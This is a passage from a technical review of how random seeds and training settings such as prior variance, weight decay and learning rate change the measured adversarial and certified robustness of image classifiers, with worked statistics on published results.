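These figures come from one run of each network, but the slopes indicate where a spread could arise. Between radii of 0.1 and 0.25, the ordinary network loses 49.5 points, an average of 330 points per unit of radius. At the midpoint, 0.175, a 15% factor would give a spread of 0.175 × 330 × 0.15, or about 8.7 points. The same calculation gives 1.1 points for the adversarially trained network. Around 0.75, it gives 6.5 points for the adversarially trained network and none for the ordinary one.

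If adversarial training multiplied every distance by the same number, the peak in the spread would move to larger radii but keep its height. The customary radius would then fall on the slope of the curve, where runs can still differ, instead of beyond it.

A weak attack has a similar effect. An attack can only overestimate d(x), as Scionis and colleagues note, so the measured curve is shifted toward larger radii than the true one. A large radius can therefore still fall on the sloped part of the measured curve, which probably explains the large differences that Feng and colleagues found under FGSM.

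### Floors and ceilings

Scores cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, and this limits the spread whatever causes it. Write each score as a fraction a between 0 and 1, and let m be the mean over runs. Because a² is never larger than a, the average of a² is at most m. The variance is the average of a² minus m², so

standard deviation ≤ √(m(1 − m))

This limit applies to a standard deviation that divides by the number of runs, R. Dividing by R − 1 instead multiplies the limit by √(R/(R − 1)), a 22% increase for three runs.

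The standard deviation across runs can be at most 50 points when mean robust accuracy is 50%, 21.8 points when it is 5%, 9.9 when it is 1% and 3.2 when it is 0.1%. It reaches this limit only if every run scores either 0 or 100%. This could happen with a set of points that Göpfert and colleagues constructed, which all lie at a Euclidean distance of exactly 1 from a curved boundary. Robust accuracy on these points drops from 100% to zero at radius 1. If the distances were all 0.99 in one run and 1.01 in another, the runs would score 0 and 100% at that radius.

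The bound is loose for real networks. A mean of 5% still permits a standard deviation of 21.8 points, if one run in twenty scores 100% and the rest score zero. A low mean therefore does not rule out the unusually large spread of PSVI on CIFAR-10. If no run exceeds some maximum M, the bound on the standard deviation tightens to √(m(M − m)), where m is the mean. With a mean of 5% and a maximum of 10%, that is 5 points.

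Runs therefore agree closely at a large radius only if every run's curve has fallen by then. In the invented example, a run with distances three times the typical ones would score 43% at radius 4 and 4% at radius 8, while the others would score almost nothing.

A run's robust accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy on unmodified images, which hardly differs between seeds. At a very small radius, the attack causes few additional errors in any run, so the robust scores stay close together, just below that limit.

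### Percentage points and relative differences

The spreads so far are in percentage points. As a share of the typical accuracy, the spread can keep growing with the radius. In the invented example, it is 0.8% at radius 0.25, 13% at radius 1 and 53% at radius 2. The accuracy of the run with c = 1.15 is 1.3 times that of the run with c = 0.85 at radius 1, 3 times at radius 2, 12 times at radius 3 and almost 90 times at radius 4.

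For a common factor c, the relative spread is ε f(ε)/S(ε) times the standard deviation of c. It grows with the radius when the curve falls faster than any power of the radius, as the invented curve does. If the curve instead ended in a tail proportional to 1/ε², the relative spread would settle at twice the standard deviation of c.

When Feng and colleagues re-tested a Bayesian MNIST network that another group had proposed as robust, the spread at the larger radius was smaller in percentage points but larger relative to accuracy. After they corrected the attack code, accuracy under a 15-step PGD attack was 4.22 ± 0.11% at radius 0.16 and 0.04 ± 0.01% at radius 0.3. The ± value fell by about 90%, but rose from under 3% of the accuracy to about a quarter of it. Under FGSM, accuracy at the same radii was 24.04 ± 0.95% and 8.63 ± 0.62%, so the ± value rose from 4% to 7% of the accuracy.

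The claim that differences become negligible at a large radius therefore applies to differences in percentage points, which are the sensible measure for most purposes. At radius 4, the 90-fold ratio means that one network classifies 44 of 10,000 test pictures correctly and the other averages about 0.5, and neither is of any use against such an attacker. Relative differences matter more to someone who reports that a method "doubles" robust accuracy from a very low base.

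### Where the account is too simple

The tangent works only for small changes. If a new setting doubled every distance in the invented example, the formula would give an accuracy of 105% at radius 1.5, whereas the correct value, S(0.75), is 74%. At large radii, the formula is inaccurate even for modest factors. At radius 4 it gives a relative spread of 213%, but an even split between c = 0.85 and c = 1.15 gives 98%. Changing a learning rate or a prior variance by a factor of ten or more may well change distances too much for the tangent, and one then has to compare whole curves.

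Runs may also reorder the inputs, so that an image that is hard to attack in one run is easy to attack in another. If runs differed only by shifting all distances by the same amount or multiplying them by the same factor, the order would stay the same and the rank correlation between two runs would be 1. Among the 12 MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues, the average rank correlation was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and it was as low as 0.13 for one pair. Those networks had different architectures, though, and similar architectures tended to agree more. Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks with five seeds and found that the distance varied less across seeds for one image than across images for one seed. This suggests that much of the order survives retraining, but they give no correlation.

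Reordering alone has little effect on the overall score because when one picture's distance drops below the radius, another's usually rises above it. If pictures crossed independently, the standard deviation of the score would be at most 0.5/√N for N pictures, which is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 pictures and 5 points for 100. Le and Cao tested 100 inputs per network and measured a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points, so most of their variation must come from distances that moved together.

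When inputs' distances to the boundary change together, some can grow while others shrink. In a linear classifier, changing the constant b shifts the boundary towards one class and away from the other. Distances shrink for the first class and grow by the same amount for the second, so the overall score may hardly change even though accuracy on each class does.

Finally, the shape of the curve can differ between runs. Two curves that cross must differ by more than a common shift or factor, because either would move the whole curve to one side. Cubuk and colleagues saw a change of shape on ImageNet, where adversarial training with single-step attacks helped considerably at radii between 0.2 and 32 levels but not appreciably below 0.2. At 0.2 levels, one ordinary network lost less accuracy than two adversarially trained ones, though the networks also differed in architecture, which may explain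 part of the reversal.

The training radius can change the shape of the curve. Risse and colleagues examined networks trained with both adversarial training and a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the data. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the slope of the curve changed at about 0.1, the radius used in training. They suggest that such training may leave many inputs just over that distance from a decision boundary. If so, small differences between runs would produce a large spread at or slightly above the training radius, which is where papers often report their results.

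## Networks that differ only in their random seed

The bands that Feng and colleagues plotted mix the effects of seeds and hyperparameters. Le and Cao isolated the effect of the seed by training networks with identical settings but different seeds. The networks classified unmodified pictures almost equally well, but the share of pictures on which a verifier could prove each network robust differed by tens of percentage points.

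### Ten seeds on two datasets

Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST and ten on pictures of the Martian surface from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where the task is to detect frost. All were ResNet4s, residual networks small enough for a verifier to handle. The seeds ran from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. They used ordinary training, with a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate that started at 0.0001 and dropped to 30% of its value every 30 epochs. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 inputs per network.

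Accuracy on unmodified pictures was 99.468 ± 0.057% on MNIST and 84.335 ± 0.198% on Mars frost, where the second figure is the standard deviation over the ten seeds. Certified accuracy varied much more:

| Dataset | Radius | In levels out of 255 | Mean certified accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 1.5 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 1.8 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
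| MNIST | 0.008 | 2.0 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 67.5 | 4.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 0.18 | 55.8 | 6.3 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 48.4 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 0.23 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The best and worst MNIST seeds differed by up to 83 points. Someone who trained only one network could have concluded either that this architecture is robust at these radii or that it is hardly robust at all.

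The radii are very small. The MNIST radii are about a fortieth of the reference radius of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the Mars frost radii are all less than a quarter of the step between adjacent pixel levels, so an image stored in whole levels could not represent such a small change.

### Checking the figures against the distances

If runs differ by a common shift in all distances, the spread is roughly the slope of the robustness curve times the standard deviation of the shift. The average MNIST curve falls from 81.6% to 22.3% between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. A spread of 28.9 points would then require a shift with a standard deviation of about 0.001, which is 14% of the middle radius, 0.007.

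This estimate is rough because the average of several shifted curves is flatter than each of them. If one network's accuracy drops sharply at 0.006 and another's at 0.008, the average declines gradually between the two. The individual curves are therefore steeper than 30 points per 0.001, so a smaller shift would be enough.

To allow for this, suppose that the distances within each run follow a bell curve and that the shift between runs follows another. Their variances add up in the average curve:

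(total standard deviation)² = (standard deviation between images)² + (standard deviation between seeds)²

The three MNIST means fit a bell curve centred on 0.0071 with a total standard deviation of 0.0012. About half of the variance has to come from the seeds to produce a spread of 28.9 points at 0.007. The standard deviations between seeds and within each run are then both about 0.00085, or 12% of the radius. At its steepest, each run's curve would fall by 47 points per 0.001, compared with 33 for the average curve.

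The same values predict spreads of about 21 points at a radius of 0.006 and 23 at 0.008. Le and Cao measured 22.3 and 20.5, so a common shift describes the MNIST results well. A common factor would fit about as well, because the three radii are so close together. Extending the fitted curve puts mean certified accuracy below 1% at a radius of 0.01. The reference radius is thirty times larger than that, and all ten networks would presumably score zero there.

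With ten runs, though, a standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so the rise from 22.3 to 28.9 and the fall to 20.5 could be partly chance. A companion paper, *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (2026), provides a further check. Le and Cao started with ten unpruned networks per dataset, whose results match those in the table. They removed between 10% and 80% of the convolutional weights, smallest first, and retrained the networks, which produced eight more groups of ten.

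In the unpruned MNIST group and the seven groups pruned by up to 70%, the spread was largest at a radius of 0.007, where mean certified accuracy was between 34 and 60%. Pruning by 80% shortened the distances, and the spread was then largest at 0.006. At radii of 0.006, 0.007 and 0.008, that group had mean certified accuracies of 51.2%, 16.6% and 2.1%, with standard deviations of 16.8, 14.3 and 4.3 points. This shift to a smaller radius is expected if the spread depends on how many inputs have distances close to the radius. The groups are not independent evidence, since they all come from the same ten networks.

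On Mars frost the spread was largest at the largest radius. This is consistent with the distance account, which predicts a narrower spread only after the curve flattens. Le and Cao did not test radii large enough to see it flatten. The mean fell by about 5 points per 0.0001 between the two smallest radii and by 9 points per 0.0001 between the two largest, so the curve was still getting steeper.

At the five smaller Mars frost radii, the spread is 4.9 to 6.3 points, close to the 5 points that 100 images can produce by crossing the radius independently. Only the spread at 0.0009, 11.8 points, is clearly larger. Dividing it by the slope gives a shift of about 0.00013, again 14% of the radius.

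### Training length and time-outs

Part of the spread in certified accuracy between seeds may come from different training lengths. To compare robustness more fairly, Le and Cao stopped each training run once test accuracy reached a threshold, 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars frost. One seed may reach the threshold many epochs before another. The resulting spread would still be an effect of the seed, but training for a fixed number of epochs might remove it.

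The stopping rule also exaggerates the contrast with ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, certified accuracy varied about 500 times as much as ordinary accuracy (28.9 points against 0.057). The networks all stopped training soon after reaching the same accuracy threshold, which left little room for their ordinary accuracy to differ.

Time-outs are probably a larger problem. Le and Cao counted the properties that the verifier proved within five minutes, so a time-out presumably lowers a network's score as much as a counterexample does. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls a time-out on a robust input a false negative. Some networks are easier to verify than others. In their pruning paper, for example, Le and Cao attribute the better scores of lightly pruned networks to a simpler search for the verifier. A seed might also affect how easy a network is to verify, as well as the distances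 themselves.

The steep drop in the MNIST curve also suggests time-outs. Mean certified accuracy fell from 82 to 22% while the radius grew by only a third. In the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of Paiton and colleagues, accuracy fell from 51 to 2% as the radius grew to two and a half times its starting value. The datasets and norms differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence. But if a verifier runs out of time on most images above a certain radius, and that radius differs between networks, each network's curve would drop steeply at a different radius, which is what the MNIST figures look like. Bosman and colleagues also warn that time-outs widen the gap between the distance a verifier can prove and the true distance.

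Running PGD on the same ten networks would help settle this, because an attack's result does not depend on how easy a network is to verify. If robust accuracy under PGD also varied by 29 points, the seeds would have to be changing the true distances.

### Comparison with published gains

Le and Cao compared the spread between their seeds with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 percentage points and the next largest 8.5. None of the papers gave a confidence interval or any other measure of uncertainty. If the spread is larger than a reported improvement, a lucky seed might explain the improvement.

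To allow for having only ten seeds, they used a chi-square test. It compares the measured standard deviation s with a reference value σ₀, here the published gain:

χ² = (R − 1) s² / σ₀²

With R = 10 runs, this statistic averages 9 if the true standard deviation equals the gain. For MNIST at radius 0.007, it is about 77, and the probability of a value that high by chance is about 5 in 10 trillion. For Mars frost at radius 0.0009, the probability is 17% when the standard deviation is compared with the largest gain and 4.6% when it is compared with the second largest. The Mars frost result is weaker than the 4.6% suggests, because Le and Cao tested the radius with the largest spread out of six. At the other five, the standard deviation was below both gains.

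The published gains come from methods designed for certified robustness, many of which put a verifier's limits into the training loss or restrict how fast the network's output can change. Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, so their variation between seeds may not apply to these methods. If two methods each have a standard deviation of σ between seeds and a paper reports one run of each, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 σ. With σ = 28.9, that is 41 points, and a gain of 9.85 could easily come from the seeds alone. The same gain would be convincing if σ were 1, because the standard deviation of the difference would be only 1.4 points.

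Results from ordinarily trained networks do not show which value applies to certified training. Bosman and colleagues mention that certified training is often unstable, so its spread may not be small. For adversarial training, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.7 points over three seeds, under attacks that change a few pixels. Le and Cao are right that the 11 papers should have reported uncertainty, but their own figures do not show that the gains are unreliable.

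Their criticism applies more directly to their pruning paper, which used the same kind of network. There they recommend pruning 40 to 50% of the weights for MNIST. At a radius of 0.007, networks with 40% pruned had a mean certified accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 54.3% for unpruned ones. With ten networks per group and standard deviations of 27 to 29 points, the difference between two means has a standard error of about 12.5 points if the groups are treated as independent. The 5.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The drop to 16.6% with 80% pruned is too large to dismiss as chance.

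### Does a lucky seed stay lucky?

If a seed produces a better network, that network should also do better on pictures that nobody used to select it. Le and Cao tested this by measuring certified accuracy on two sets of inputs and calculating the correlation across the ten networks. For MNIST, the correlation was 0.989 at radius 0.006, 0.986 at 0.007 and 0.966 at 0.008. Correlations this high would be expected if a seed lengthens or shortens all distances together, but they could also arise if some networks were harder to verify on every input.

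For Mars frost, the correlations were lower and uneven. From the smallest radius to the largest, they were 0.834, 0.416, 0.311, 0.455, 0.576 and 0.733. If both sets have the same variance, a correlation of 0.311 means that about a third of that variance comes from differences between networks that hold for both sets, and the rest from how particular networks happen to treat particular images. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not generalise. But with only ten networks, the 95% confidence interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 by the usual approximation, so that correlation is compatible with no relationship and with a strong one. The MNIST interval at 0.008 runs from about 0.86 to 0.99.

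Le and Cao advise against verifying several seeds and keeping the best, but this would have worked for their MNIST networks if they had chosen the seed on one set of inputs and reported the score on another.

Ordinary accuracy varies with the seed differently from adversarial robustness. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%. With longer training and 500 seeds, the standard deviation was 0.20 points. Once accuracy had levelled off, further epochs did not narrow the spread, and Picard inferred that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

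Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested that inference and found almost no support for it. Jordan trained a similar network 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each, and divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were on average only 0.02 points better than the mean on the second. The run that scored highest on the first half was not above average on the second.

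Jordan's explanation is that fully trained networks make mistakes on different images almost independently. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy on n images is

√( Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) ) / n

For the 64-epoch networks, this formula gives 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. In one example from the paper, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the mistakes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. After removing the part of the variance that independent mistakes explain, Jordan estimated that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

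Networks that differ only in their seed vary slightly in ordinary accuracy, mostly because of which images happen to be in the test set. Their certified accuracy on MNIST varies much more, and that variation would remain with a million test images because it comes from real differences between the networks.

In some of Jordan's experiments, ordinary accuracy behaved more like certified accuracy. After only four epochs of training, its standard deviation between runs was 0.56 points. Independent mistakes explained little of this, and runs that did well on one half of the test set tended to do well on the other. This is relevant to Le and Cao's networks, which may have stopped training before they had settled. True accuracy also varied for BERT-Large, a language model whose accuracy can differ by more than 15 points between runs of fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Over 1,000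 such runs, the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was 2.08 points. The variation was also larger when the test set differed from the training data. Across 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects, a difference Jordan could not explain.

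*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports a similar contrast for pictures degraded by corruptions such as noise and blur. Eight seeds of one ResNet-18 recipe scored between 68.2 and 68.5% on clean ImageNet pictures, but between 34.2 and 37.6% on corrupted ones. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 1.0 points. One seed accounts for much of the spread on corrupted pictures, since the other seven scored at most 35.8%. Unlike attacks, corruptions aren't chosen to fool a particular network, but these results also suggest that networks with nearly the same accuracy on clean pictures can differ on altered ones.

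Networks with equal scores can also disagree on individual inputs. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) measured how consistently language models trained with different seeds gave the same prediction for the same input. They found significant variation in both this consistency and overall scores.

### Distances for single images

Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks with and without adversarial training, using five seeds for each, and measured how far an image had to move, in the Euclidean norm, before the prediction changed. For the image they plotted, this distance varied much less across the five seeds than it did across images for one seed. They therefore analysed only one seed per CIFAR-10 network.

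That is reasonable for a study of how boundaries are shaped, but robust accuracy may still vary noticeably with the seed. Suppose that images' distances to the boundary follow a normal distribution, and that changing the seed shifts them all by an amount whose standard deviation is a fifth as large. At an attack radius equal to the median distance, robust accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across seeds.

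The two MNIST studies differ on how much the seed matters. In the bell-curve fit to Le and Cao's results, seeds contribute as much variance as images, whereas Paiton and colleagues found that seeds contribute much less. Different architectures, norms or time-outs may explain this. Time-outs would not affect Paiton and colleagues, who searched for the boundary with an optimiser rather than trying to prove robustness. They also show their comparison across seeds for only one image, and another image might be more sensitive to the seed.

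*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) gives a rough third figure. Three MNIST networks, each with three layers of 30 units and an output layer, had average distances of 0.0227, 0.0183 and 0.0194 in the maximum norm. Their standard deviation is about 11% of the mean, close to the 12% from the fit to Le and Cao's results. This agreement is weak evidence because there are only three networks, and they may have differed in more than their seeds.

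A new seed can also change the direction in which a network is vulnerable without changing the distance to its nearest adversarial example. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), networks with different initial weights had the same accuracy and similar resistance to attack, but one attack found adversarial examples for them in different directions from the original image. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds had fewer shared invariances, meaning input changes that both networks ignore, after ordinary training than after adversarial training. Robust accuracy does not measure such differences because it depends only on how far away the nearest mistake is.

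## Priors, weight decay, learning rate and training length in ordinarily trained networks

Feng and colleagues varied prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and training length together and plotted one band per method. Other researchers have varied these settings separately, with less clear-cut results than one might expect, partly because a setting can make a network's output change more slowly without moving its decision boundary.

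### How a setting can move the boundary

In the approximation of Cubuk and colleagues, an input's distance is the gap between its two highest logits divided by the rate at which an attack closes it. An upper limit on the rate turns this into a guarantee. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that causes it. If β is this constant for the gap, then

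d(x) ≥ gap(x) / β

as Lyu and Li (2019) show in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. For a given gap, a smoother network (one with a lower β) therefore has a larger guaranteed distance.

However, the gap often changes too. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, point out that rescaling a network's output does not move its decision boundary. For example, halving every weight in a four-layer ReLU network without biases divides all its logits by 16. The gap and the rate both shrink to a sixteenth, so every input stays as far from the boundary as before.

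The size of the weights does matter during training, because it determines which examples influence the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖ d))

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean norm of the weights and d is the example's Euclidean distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier gets it wrong. The example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + exp(‖w‖ d)). If ‖w‖ is 20, an example at a distance of 0.05 pulls about 6,000 times as hard as one at 0.5. If ‖w‖ is 2, it pulls only 1.8 times as hard. With large weights, the few nearest examples determine where the boundary goes, whereas with small weights nearly all of them do.

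### Prior variance

A narrow prior keeps a Bayesian network's weights small. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this makes the network more robust. They trained small networks, with three hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 units, on 5,000 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST. The prior for every weight was a bell curve around zero, and the inference method was PSVI. They ran three versions of a 20-step PGD attack at radius 0.1 on 1,000 test images and kept the strongest result. The figures are averages over five seeds:

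| Prior variance | MNIST, clean (%) | MNIST, Lipschitz estimate | MNIST, PGD (%) | FashionMNIST, clean (%) | FashionMNIST, Lipschitz estimate | FashionMNIST, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 94.5 | 28.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 | 26.8 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 94.8 | 55.8 | 30.9 | 82.7 | 75.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 93.3 | 224.7 | 20.5 | 80.5 | 177.4 | 8.8 |

Narrower priors produced smoother networks, but not reliably more robust ones. With a variance of 0.01, the network gave every picture the same answer, so no attack could change its output, but it was useless as a classifier. Among the other three networks, the one with the middle variance had the highest robust accuracy on MNIST, while on FashionMNIST robust accuracy rose slightly as the prior widened. Networks with narrower priors also did not consistently fit the training data worse. On FashionMNIST,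 the network with a variance of 10 had the lowest training accuracy of the three, 87.9%.

The gap between logits may have shrunk along with the Lipschitz constant. Blaas and Roberts consider this explanation but doubt it, because the loss under attack mostly fell as the networks became smoother. The lower loss is only weak evidence against the explanation, since the loss depends on the scale of the logits. If an attack already succeeds on most images, shrinking all the logits reduces the networks' confidence in their wrong answers, which lowers the loss without correcting any of them. On MNIST, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.1 lowered the loss under attack from 6.6 to 3.6, but robust accuracy also fell, from 30.9% to 23.6%.

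The Lipschitz estimates also cover distances that are too large. Blaas and Roberts computed them from pairs of test images, and two MNIST digits usually differ by nearly 1 in the maximum norm because some pixel is white in one and black in the other. Estimates over such distances can miss a steep slope within 0.1 of an image.

The radius of 0.1 is a third of the reference radius for MNIST and the full reference radius for FashionMNIST. Among the non-constant networks, robust accuracy varied by 10.4 points on MNIST and 2.6 points on FashionMNIST. The distance account predicts this difference, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. Blaas and Roberts don't report the spread across seeds, so some of the variation could come from seeds. If robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error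 of 3.2 points. The 7.3-point difference between variances of 0.1 and 1 on MNIST would then be suggestive but not conclusive.

### Why weight decay resembles a Gaussian prior

Weight decay is the nearest equivalent of prior variance in an ordinary network. Suppose one wants only the single most probable set of weights θ, given N training examples and a bell-curve prior with variance v. By Bayes' rule,

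p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) · exp(−‖θ‖² / 2v)

The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. If L(θ) is its average over the examples, taking minus the logarithm of both sides and dividing by N gives

L(θ) + ‖θ‖² / (2Nv) + constant

The most probable weights minimise this sum. Its gradient is ∇L(θ) + θ/(Nv), and weight decay with strength λ adds λθ to the gradient of the loss. The two are the same if

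λ = 1/(Nv)

A weight decay of 0.0005 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images corresponds to a prior variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2 per weight. With 5,000 images, the four variances that Blaas and Roberts tried correspond to weight decays from 0.02 down to 0.00002. Training without weight decay corresponds to an infinitely wide prior.

A Bayesian network, however, uses the whole posterior. In PSVI, the prior pulls each weight's mean towards zero, as weight decay does, but also pulls its variance towards v. The difference is greatest for weights that the data do not constrain, such as those on pixels that are black in every training picture. Weight decay shrinks these weights to zero, which increases the distance from a picture to a linear classifier's decision boundary. In a Bayesian network they keep their full prior distribution, so every sampled network has random weights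 there, and only averaging over the networks can reduce their effect.

The correspondence between weight decay and a prior also assumes that training reaches the minimum, and real training often stops earlier. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's output to a standard spread. Shrinking that layer's weights therefore doesn't change the network's predictions, and weight decay there mainly affects how much each update changes the weights' direction. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. The variant AdamW applies weight decay after this division, which in effect gives each weight a different prior variance.

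### Measurements of weight decay

Galloway and colleagues revisited an experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. The original classifier misclassified 1.6% of unmodified digits and 99% of digits attacked with FGSM at radius 0.25. Galloway and colleagues started from random weights and used very strong weight decay (3.25), which reduced the error under attack to 64% but raised the error on unmodified digits to about 4%. FGSM is the strongest possible maximum-norm attack on a linear classifier, so a weak attack cannot explain the improvement.

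They also compared two small four-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with a weight decay of 0.001 and one with none, under 20-step PGD at radii up to 128/255. Below 16/255, the network with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate, with the largest gap, 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255, where accuracy had fallen to about 15%, the network without weight decay was more accurate. The two curves cross, so weight decay must have changed the shape of the robustness curve.

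This is the most detailed measurement of weight decay's effect across radii, but it probably does not describe ordinary training. According to the training procedure, both networks switched to adversarial training after 50 of their 250 epochs. Their accuracy is consistent with this, since ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks score close to zero at radii well below 16/255.

### Learning rate

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied two kinds of attack by attackers who cannot see inside the network. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains other networks, called surrogates, finds adversarial examples for them and hopes the target makes the same mistakes. Zimmer and Karame used ten surrogates with various architectures. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly submits altered pictures to the target and observes its output. For this they used Square Attack with up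 to 500 queries per picture.

They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, changing one setting at a time, and attacked 1,000 test images at a radius of 8/255. Each figure is an average over three runs. Some of the results for single networks:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under transfer attack (%) | Accuracy under query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
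| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 |

Lower learning rates helped against transfer attacks and higher ones against query attacks. Zimmer and Karame report improvements of up to 64% and 28%, respectively. These figures are differences in percentage points, and both match results for ensembles of three networks that were trained on separate parts of the data and had their outputs averaged. In these ensembles, accuracy rose from 2 to 66% under the transfer attack and from 20 to 48% under the query attack. For single networks, the largest differences were 49 points under the transfer attack and 16 under the query attack.

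On ImageNet the pattern was similar, but the benefit against transfer attacks was smaller. Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11 to 20%, but lowered clean accuracy from 69 to 47% and accuracy under the query attack from 34 to 12%. The lower clean accuracy explains part of the drop under the query attack, but the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under that attack also fell, from about half to about a quarter.

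### The smoothness argument

Zimmer and Karame explain both effects by smoothness. Their argument starts with how sharply the loss curves around the weights that training finds. If the loss is ½hθ² for a single weight θ, where h is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − ηh), so the weight settles only if ηh is below 2. Training can therefore settle only in minima with curvature below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, or below 20,000 at a rate of 0.0001.

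Curvature with respect to the weights tends to correlate with curvature with respect to the input. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a small change in the input has a similar effect to a small change in those weights. Zimmer and Karame measured input curvature on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose as the learning rate fell.

For query attacks, they use a known lower bound on the size of a successful change in the Euclidean norm:

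‖δ‖ ≥ c/g − 2κc²/g³

Here c is how much the loss must rise before the prediction changes, g is the size of the loss gradient and κ is the largest input curvature. If c and g are both 1, raising κ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the bound from 0.8 to 0.4. This supports the claim that changing a smoother network's prediction takes a larger input change, but only if c and g stay the same. A new learning rate can alter both.

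Zimmer and Karame state that a less smooth target lowers an upper bound on the probability that an attack transfers, but in their formula more curvature makes a denominator smaller and so raises the bound. The bound can fall only if the gradients of the target and surrogate become less alike. They did observe this at low learning rates, where the median cosine similarity between the two gradients approached 0, meaning unrelated directions, compared with around 0.25 at high learning rates.

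Low learning rates may therefore protect a network by making it unlike the surrogates, without moving its boundary further from the inputs. The similarity measurement used a surrogate trained with a learning rate of 0.1, and the attack used ten surrogates trained with default settings. An attacker who trained surrogates with a low learning rate might succeed more often. The networks that scored 48% would probably score close to zero under PGD, as ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks usually do at 8/255. Their adversarial examples are within the radius, but the transfer attack didn't find them.

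### Batch size, momentum and weight decay under the same attacks

Zimmer and Karame expected larger batches to act like a lower learning rate, and they did under transfer attacks. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised a single network's accuracy under these attacks from 0 to 27%, while clean accuracy fell from 95 to 91%. Under the query attack, accuracy varied between 28 and 36% across batch sizes, with no steady trend.

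Momentum carries part of each update over into the next. Varying it between 0.8 and 0.95 made almost no difference to single networks. At 0.99, accuracy under the query attack fell from 28% to 17%, but clean accuracy also fell by ten percentage points.

Reducing weight decay helped against transfer attacks, but inconsistently. At strengths of 0.000002, 0.000004 and 0.000008, single networks scored 27, 41 and 18%. Changes this small are unlikely to have such large effects, so the jumps probably reflect differences between runs, even though each figure averages three runs. Under the query attack, accuracy showed no clear trend up to a weight decay of 0.004, staying between 23 and 34%, then fell to 16% at the two strongest settings, where clean accuracy was also much lower.

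The default configuration appears in all four sets of experiments, which gives a rough check on the noise. Its accuracy under the query attack was 26% in the learning-rate experiments, 28% in those on weight decay, 29% in those on momentum and 34% in those on batch size. This 8-point range is half the largest effect of the learning rate on single networks. Different samples of 1,000 test images could explain some of the range, but the standard error from sampling is only about 1.4 points.

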